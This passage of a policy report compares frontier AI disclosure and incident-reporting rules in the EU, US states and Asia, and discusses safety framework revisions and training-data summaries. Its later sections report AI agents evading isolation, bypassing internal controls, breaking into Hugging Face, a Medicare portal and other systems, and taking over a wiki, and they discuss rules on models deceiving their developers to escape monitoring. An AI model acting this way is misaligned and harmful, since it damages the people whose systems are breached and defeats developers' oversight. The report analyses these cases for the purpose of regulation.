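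Article 32 of the Korean act sets out the duties for high-performance AI, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company whose system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore receives an account of the company's safety work, which is more than a simple notice. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) contrasts what it calls Korea's "minimal enforcement" with EU rules under which the government evaluates tools before launch. This overstates the difference for general-purpose models, because the EU does not require official approval before their release either.

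For now the ministry can do little to make companies comply. The government has promised a grace period of at least one year for both fines and fact-finding investigations, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The earliest fines could come in late January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* predicts that the delay will last several years and quotes ministry documents describing its intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to Park (2026). A large developer could easily pay that, so its compliance will depend on whether it wants to stay on good terms with the ministry.

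### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require developers to notify anyone of a new model, and it contains no fines. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government look into harmful cases and offer guidance.

The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests advanced models but depends on developers' consent. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this does not guarantee the institute will see a model before release. The committee named ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a duty to provide safety evidence before release.

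Ministers agree with part of this diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote, "We cannot rely solely on the companies". A week later the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as a very broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On either reading, officials would have to start the inquiry themselves, and neither account describes a duty on developers to announce a model.

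The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then ruled out a more ambitious law. On 6 December 2026 he rejected mandatory outside testing before release and warned that extra rules could make American models harder to get in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports him as saying that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass". Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could more easily leave it or delay a launch there. This argument has much less force against requiring a notice, which costs a developer almost nothing and delays no launch.

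### What the filings leave out

| Rule | What triggers it | What the authority learns | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Training a very large model, or planning to | Training plans, security of the weights, red-team results | Included, since the duty did not depend on release |
| EU, Article 52 | A model has crossed the systemic-risk line or will do so | Evidence that it crosses the line, plus any argument for an exception | No notice if the model is not meant for the market |
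| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Operating as a large frontier developer in the state | Owners, addresses and contact persons | Nothing about any model |
| China | Opening a covered service to the public | The algorithm, the service and its security assessment | No filing |
| South Korea | A system above the compute threshold | Results of the company's safety work | Probably no duty if the company never offers the system to others |
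| Japan, United Kingdom | No filing duty | What developers choose to share | What developers choose to share |

The revoked American order would have given officials the most information before a model's release, because it combined early notice with technical detail. The surviving rules don't combine the two. The Commission is notified early but at first receives little more than a compute figure, while the CAC receives more detail about how a service behaves, but only once the provider is preparing to open it to the public.

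The filings still required largely do not cover models that stay inside a company, and the British committee listed weak controls on internal use among its ten gaps. The American states' separate rules on summaries of internal risk partly make up for this. But those summaries cover only what the developer chose to assess, and they may arrive after staff have been using a model for months.

Anthropic's disclosure of three unreleased models in December 2026 illustrates the difference. The EU would have been entitled to notice only if the models crossed its threshold and Anthropic meant to sell them in Europe. The New York and Illinois disclosure statements, had they been required then, would have listed Anthropic's address and owners but not the models.

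## What developers must publish about their models and safety practices

EU and American state laws require developers to write and post online up to three documents: a safety framework describing the company's general approach to safety, a transparency report on each new model, and a summary of the training data. Outsiders depend on these documents to learn how a company handles danger, because government filings identify a developer or a model but contain little about safety practices.

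### The safety framework

In a typical safety framework, a developer names a model ability it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for this ability and what safeguards it will add if a model shows the ability in testing. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

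A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten subjects under SB 53, according to the text in AGORA:

- use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses them
- the safeguards it applies in response
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
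- use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report
- cybersecurity for unreleased model weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- internal governance to make sure that staff follow these procedures
- risks from internal use of its models, including a model that gets around the company's oversight

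New York and Illinois copied California's list of subjects that a developer's framework must cover. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's Attorney General could therefore object more easily to a vague framework.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the statutes defines "material modification".

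Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must attach a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). But the Code calls for a public summary of the framework only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the American laws give the public more information on this subject than the EU does.

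### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The state laws require a large frontier developer to "comply with" its framework, so a developer that departs from it breaks the law even if no other rule required the skipped step and nobody was hurt.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before the model is released, but skips the test because a competitor is about to launch. SB 53 does not require outside testing, but the California Attorney General could still sue the developer for breaking its promise. If the developer claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, that claim could be a second violation, because a large frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law makes an exception for statements that were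 reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a company that misread an ambiguous test result.

A rival whose framework promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could skip the same test without breaking its promise. Both companies would have released equally untested models, but the law would penalize only the one that had promised more. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise any developer to use less committal wording and fewer numbers.

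Legislators had reasons to accept this weakness. Experts do not agree on how much testing is enough, and a standard fixed in 2025 could soon have become outdated. A developer also has some incentive to avoid a weak framework, since customers, employees and journalists can compare it with those of its competitors.

The statutes set a low minimum. A large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document", so the Attorney General could argue that a framework too vague to describe the company's approach does not count as one. SB 53 gives courts little guidance on how much detail a framework needs to qualify. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional publication requirements, so the state could ask for more without passing another law.

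It can also be unclear which of a company's documents is binding. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found that the latter follows SB 53's language on revisions almost word for word. If only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts as the framework under the law, Anthropic could depart from the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

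### How frameworks change

A developer can also rewrite its standard. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments across twelve revisions to find out how much of this rewriting companies explain. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the company's account of the revision alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

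Eight of the revisions came with such an account, usually a changelog or an announcement. The other four, all by xAI, had none. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment or class of commitments changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or class was affected, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
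| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Readers therefore could not properly identify 64 percent of the changes from what the companies told them.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to a little under half if the 173 new commitments developers added also count as changes. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not properly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

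For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020–2024, such as a doubling. The next version of the threshold dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number, an enforcer would find it much harder to prove that a model had crossed the threshold.

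When Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy, it usually publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. It explained at length why it had loosened commitments that applied regardless of what competitors did, but did not mention that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

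SB 53's duty to justify changes to a framework does not seem to have helped readers identify those changes so far. The share of changes that readers could not properly identify was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show an effect. The result is unsurprising, though, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed.

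Zhu proposes that the law require a list of changes that states the direction of each. A redline would also serve this purpose and take the developer almost no effort. For a later Anthropic revision, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear.

A significant weakness of the study is that no second person independently confirmed Zhu's judgments. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and were used for all the reliability checks. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. On a test sample, the share of changes that readers could not properly identify was 52 and 55 percent in two models' coding, compared with 58 percent in Zhu's. The exact figures are uncertain, but the main finding does not depend on them.

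SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to keep old versions of its framework online. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

The 30-day period also allows a developer to change a rule before disclosing the change. A company could drop its promise of outside testing on 1 June, release a model without that testing on 5 June and publish the new framework at the end of the month. The Attorney General could argue that the published version remained binding until the company replaced it, but the statute does not settle the point.

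### Reports on new models

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. The part required of every frontier developer is mostly product information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. This part does not have to include training compute, even though compute determines whether the law covers the model.

Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can report that a model stayed below a threshold without publishing the test questions or scores. Other researchers then have little chance of repeating the test. The Illinois General Assembly's version requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make companies easier to compare but won't add any information.

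All three states accept a system card or model card, which many companies already publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. The laws mainly prevent a covered company from releasing a frontier model without one, or from leaving out the required subjects.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains its criteria in its own framework. Companies often improve a model several times without renaming it. A developer that sets a high threshold could make a series of upgrades under a single report, even if together they changed the model a great deal.

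Models that a company uses only internally do not trigger a public report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that developers have little guidance on what to disclose about such models. They recommend covering what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who oversees it. Their list could be used for both system cards and the confidential reports that some laws require.

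In the EU, most documentation on a model is not public. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give certain information to companies that build products on its model. For the most advanced models, signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a detailed safety report.

### What developers may leave out

Developers may redact information from their published frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

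Some redactions are clearly sensible. If a company tested whether its model could help someone culture a pathogen, publishing the model's most useful answers would create the danger the test was meant to detect. "Trade secrets" is a much broader ground for redaction, because a developer could apply it to almost any detail of how it trains or tests a model.

The developer first decides what to redact, and no regulator has to approve that decision. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing paragraph would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company. Keeping the unredacted version helps only if someone entitled to see it asks for it within five years. In Illinois, outside auditors will have access to it from 2028.

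### Summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. One aim is to help copyright holders and others, such as people whose personal details were used in training, enforce their rights.

California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation from developers of generative AI systems and services. According to CalMatters, it covers systems and services released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 and made publicly available to Californians. Unlike SB 53, it has no compute or revenue threshold, so it also covers small companies and models far from the frontier.

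| | EU, Article 53 and the Commission's template | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Sources of data | Public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources | Sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
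| Description of the data | Types of data, such as text or images, and their approximate size | Number and types of data points, collection period and dates of first use |
| Legal and privacy questions | How the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content | Whether the data include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Processing | Covered mainly through the two legal points above | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
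| Synthetic data | Where it came from, including models used to generate it | Whether the developer used it |
| Updates | Every six months if training continues on new data, or sooner after a significant change | Before each new release or substantial modification |
| Secrecy | Less detail where needed to protect trade secrets | No general exception for trade secrets |

California asks for a "high-level summary" in whatever format the developer chooses, while the EU has a six-page form. The form asks developers to list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. A large newspaper could learn from the list that a developer had used its site, but the owner of a small blog probably could not, because the blog would fall outside the top 10 percent.

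AB 2013 does not require developers to list individual works, so an author may learn that a dataset contained copyrighted books but not whether theirs were among them. The law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft operation or national defense. xAI challenged the law in court, partly because it has no trade-secret exception.

Developers were slow to publish the training-content summaries that the EU requires. In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Several major providers had released updated models in those five months. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

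The group did find four summaries from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as an EU summary. They checked each against up to 242 criteria, weighted by importance, and produced two scores, one for how clear and complete the information was and one for how easily people could find, understand and use it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
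|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Apertus summary suggests that even an organization with far less money than OpenAI or Google can complete the form. Microsoft's document fell short in basic ways. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft did not say, and instead answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

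The evaluators had access only to the documents, not the training data, so a high score does not mean that a summary is true. Bria's high score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the company reported using only licensed data and the form requires relatively little detail about such data.

The search took place before the AI Office could impose fines, so it does not cover how providers have behaved since August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues may also have missed some summaries. Providers must publish them alongside the model, but there is no central register, so the group had to search websites, model repositories and technical papers. A photographer looking for evidence of copying would have to do the same for every model.

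### What companies disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data sources to the models' effects on users. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

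The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the average decline comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. They also added several companies that scored poorly.

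Some companies, however, became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but it gave no such figure in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people used their models and the effects of that use. Companies disclosed more about testing for abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer.

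SB 53 does little about most of these gaps. The transparency reports it requires concentrate on risk assessments, where large companies were already relatively open, and developers do not have to include figures on compute, energy or use. The training-data laws address one of the other gaps. None of these laws requires developers to publish how many people rely on a model for medical advice, for example, or how often that advice is bad.

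IBM's score suggests a company can disclose far more without ruining its business, although IBM mainly sells to other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. A legal minimum would be most useful in that situation, if it covers the subjects companies prefer to leave out.

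The index measures disclosure before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules, so it is a baseline for judging these laws and provides little evidence of their effects. Companies that signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

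### A comparison with investor disclosure

Anthropic disclosed its revenue, losses and future spending commitments in a November 2026 securities filing. Accounting rules determine how companies calculate revenue and losses, so investors can compare companies. Safety frameworks have no common rules, so two developers can test for the same danger, define the threshold differently and both report that their models are below it.

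Financial figures do not show how well a developer tests its models or whether its safeguards work. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much a company plans to build from its commitments to pay for computing, but not how much compute went into a particular model.

Securities law is a poor substitute for safety disclosure because its disclosure rules are based on what matters to investors. A dangerous model matters to them if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A developer might have much less to report about a risk that would fall mainly on strangers and that nobody could trace back to the company.

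Securities law's methods of checking disclosures would be useful to copy. Public companies must have independent auditors examine their annual accounts, and investors who lose money because of a misleading filing can often sue. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its safety framework or transparency reports, and members of the public cannot sue for the law's civil penalty over a false statement.

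## Reporting incidents and internal risks to government

A developer's published documents describe how it plans to prevent harm. Officials learn when those plans fail largely from incident reports, which the EU and the three American states require. Under the same laws, officials also receive confidential information about risks that haven't yet harmed anyone.

An incident-reporting rule has five parts: the event that triggers a report, the deadline, the authority that receives the report, what it must contain, and what the authority may do with it. The trigger matters most, because even a short deadline has no effect if the event doesn't count as an incident.

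### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

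Only the deception category covers events that cause no harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, a company that tested whether its model would deceive it would have to report every test in which the model did.

The catastrophic-risk category has a very high threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model's cyberattack cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody, the damage alone would not make it reportable. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

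SB 53's rule on stolen weights is also narrow. If a foreign government copied a developer's best model, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt as a result. The act's chapter on employee protection uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, but that definition does not apply to the developer's reporting duty.

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word. The EU starts from a much lower level of harm. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents". According to Standard Intelligence's *incident reporting*, the act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly cause one of the following:

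- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide and the user does, the provider would probably have to report it to the EU, because one death is enough and the model's role can be indirect. California probably would not require a report, because the developer has not lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

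The EU rules are less clear on whether developers must report cyberattacks. The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", but the act's definition does not include such a breach among its listed harms. Under the chapter, the act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack caused one of the listed harms.

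Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty for general-purpose models, so it does not settle this question.

### Deadlines and contents

The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly sets the Illinois Act's reporting deadline at 72 hours, though some summaries give it as 15 days. The table compares the four sets of rules, using the statutes, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Code.

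| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Illinois Act (from 2027) | EU (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
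| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, as in California | 24 hours, as in California | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | As in California | Date, why the event qualifies, short description | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model and its role, company's response, recommendations to authorities |
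| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| Yearly summary by the authority | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 | None in the Code |

The phrase "reasonable belief" makes it harder for a developer in New York or Illinois to delay a report by keeping its investigation open. California's deadline runs from discovery, which the statute does not define, so a company might argue that it only suspected an incident until its engineers finished investigating.

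The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. They apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The first report can have gaps as long as the company records what it doesn't yet know.

The EU's final report must also explain the root cause, including the inputs the model received and the safeguards that failed. An American developer could report to the state within three days that it had lost control of a model, discover the cause two months later and not have to disclose it. New York's office could change this, because the law lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

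Companies may hesitate to report a serious incident if doing so could be taken as admitting wrongdoing. The Code therefore states that a report is not such an admission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to EU data-protection rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but expresses doubt that the principle will hold in practice.

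### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents shows why these definitions matter. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together on the break-in.

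SB 53 was in force, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. If the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had to report any critical safety incident involving it. The company had lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, so the deception category is the only one left that could apply.

OpenAI said that the agents bypassed its internal controls, according to Merken and Scarcella. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. A coordinated cyberattack without human supervision is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used an opening that its engineers had missed. The state would have a strong case that OpenAI owed it a report if the agents hid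 their messages or disguised what they were doing, but a weak one if they only found a badly secured connection.

In the EU, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission could not have fined the company for not reporting the break-in in July, because the act's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

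Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One reason is that the act excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and this exclusion could apply to the model that most of the agents ran on. But signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, have agreed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

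General American laws on cybersecurity and personal data might also have applied. The table shows whom the company responsible for reporting would have had to notify of the attack, and by when, if it had learned of the attack on the morning of 1 July (an example date).

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Who must be told | Deadline | Was the threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California Office of Emergency Services | 16 July | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI |
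| RAISE Act | Not in force | New York Department of Financial Services | 4 July | As in California |
| Illinois Act | Not in force | State Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 4 July | As in California |
| Article 55 and the Code | In force, not yet enforceable | AI Office | 6 July | Probably, if the act covers the research model |
| Federal securities rule | In force | Investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Only for a publicly traded company, if the incident matters to its investors |
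| State data-breach laws | In force | People whose data the breach exposed, sometimes regulators | Varies by state | Only if it exposed certain personal information |

New York and Illinois would have required a faster report than California, but the shorter deadlines would have made no difference if OpenAI could say that the attack did not meet the same definition of a critical safety incident.

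Anthropic has had a similar problem. Merken and Scarcella report that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

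### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not formally report every incident involving its agents to the EU. According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

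OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If that is right, the company probably did not have to file a report. If the researchers are right, its duty to report depends on whether a failed attack counts as a serious incident. A failed attack fits more naturally under the Code's definition of a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

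Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, though it may lead them to reassess their safety framework. If they later report a serious incident, they must include any related near misses that their monitoring has found.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a discussion forum. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit this into the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the wiki was dormant. Hennis believed OpenAI had reported the episode anyway, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not.

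Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported its most serious known incident but not these two. The website's owner might well have wanted to know sooner, but the act does not include annoyance to a website owner among its harms.

The Code does require signatories to look for problems outside their own systems by reviewing media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by giving outsiders a way to report them. Hennis points out that watching public forums, one of the monitoring methods the Code suggests, could have revealed the agents on the wiki.

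In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The California and EU rules would not have given Australia an earlier warning. If the breach's direct effects were minor, it would have counted as a critical safety incident in California only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. In the EU, it might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due within five days of OpenAI learning that its model was involved, but that report would have gone to the AI Office. Neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the victim or the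 victim's government, except that California requires developers to warn a suitable authority when someone is in imminent physical danger.

### Breach laws and behavior found in testing

Victims may benefit more from laws that apply to companies in general. All 50 American states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance, as Merken and Scarcella explain. These duties can apply to any company that suffers a breach, including an AI developer. For example, if an AI agent copied customers' details from a shop's database, the shop would usually have to notify the customers.

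The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cybersecurity incidents is designed to protect investors. If a public company decides that an incident is material to investors, it must disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the likely effect on its business, within four business days. Safety researchers might learn a great deal from an incident in which a company lost control of an AI agent for a few hours, but that incident could still be immaterial to investors if the company has billions in revenue.

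As Merken and Scarcella warned, companies may still have no clear duty to publish alarming test results that involve no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no industry-specific rule.

Suppose a developer finds in testing that an unreleased model can design a dangerous new virus. The model has not deceived anyone, so the discovery is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. If the developer is large and releases the model, it must summarize its risk assessment in the model's transparency report. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, the state may learn of the danger through a confidential summary of internal risks that the public may never see.

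A broader trigger could discourage testing, because the developers that test most thoroughly would find the most alarming behavior and file the most reports, which could make them look more dangerous than competitors that had barely looked. Officials could also receive hundreds of reports of odd but harmless behavior. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in carrying out its law.

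A rule could avoid much of this by covering only specific behavior, such as an agent leaving its test environment or disabling its monitoring. Companies would have less room to argue about whether an event qualified, and officials would hear about failures before they hurt anyone. A bill in Congress would similarly require reports of attempts to evade human oversight. New York's office might be able to do the same by regulation, though a developer could object that the legislature had deliberately chosen a narrower trigger.

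### Summaries of risk from internal use

The states require confidential summaries of internal risk even when no accident has occurred, and these summaries can cover a model long before its release. A large frontier developer must summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of models, but the laws don't set a minimum number of assessments or list what they should cover. The developer must follow its own safety framework, so a framework that requires monthly assessments should lead to useful summaries, while one that requires an assessment "when appropriate" might lead to very few.

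A California developer can also replace the default quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois require the authority's agreement for such a change, so a company there could not switch to yearly summaries on its own.

Even with these summaries, officials might have had no warning of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents were running in a test, and the laws do not specify whether testing a model counts as "internal use". Even if it does, a quarterly summary would have covered the danger only if OpenAI had foreseen and assessed it, and it could have arrived well after the attack.

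In California and Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. This reduces the chance of a leak that would help attackers, but it also leaves few people able to notice when a summary lacks detail.

### The EU's model reports

Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a much fuller account of each model, called a Safety and Security Model Report, by the time they place the model on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith, but the company must then send a shorter interim report without delay.

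In the full report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Suppose the company argues that the model is safe to release because the model can't complete a cyberattack without expert help. If researchers later show that it can, the justification no longer holds and the company has to update its report.

The company must also support its argument with evidence. It must describe how it tested the model and scored the tests and, where possible, how the results compare with human performance. For each relevant test, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the company's description of a test matches what the model did, which they can't do with the summaries that American developers publish.

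Other parts of the report cover the model's design, training and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types), its safeguards and their weaknesses, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The company must also outline its plans to develop the model further over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some warning of more capable systems, though only from companies that already have a model on the market or are about to release one.

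The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The rule on public summaries is the same as for safety frameworks. Smaller companies can give less detail.

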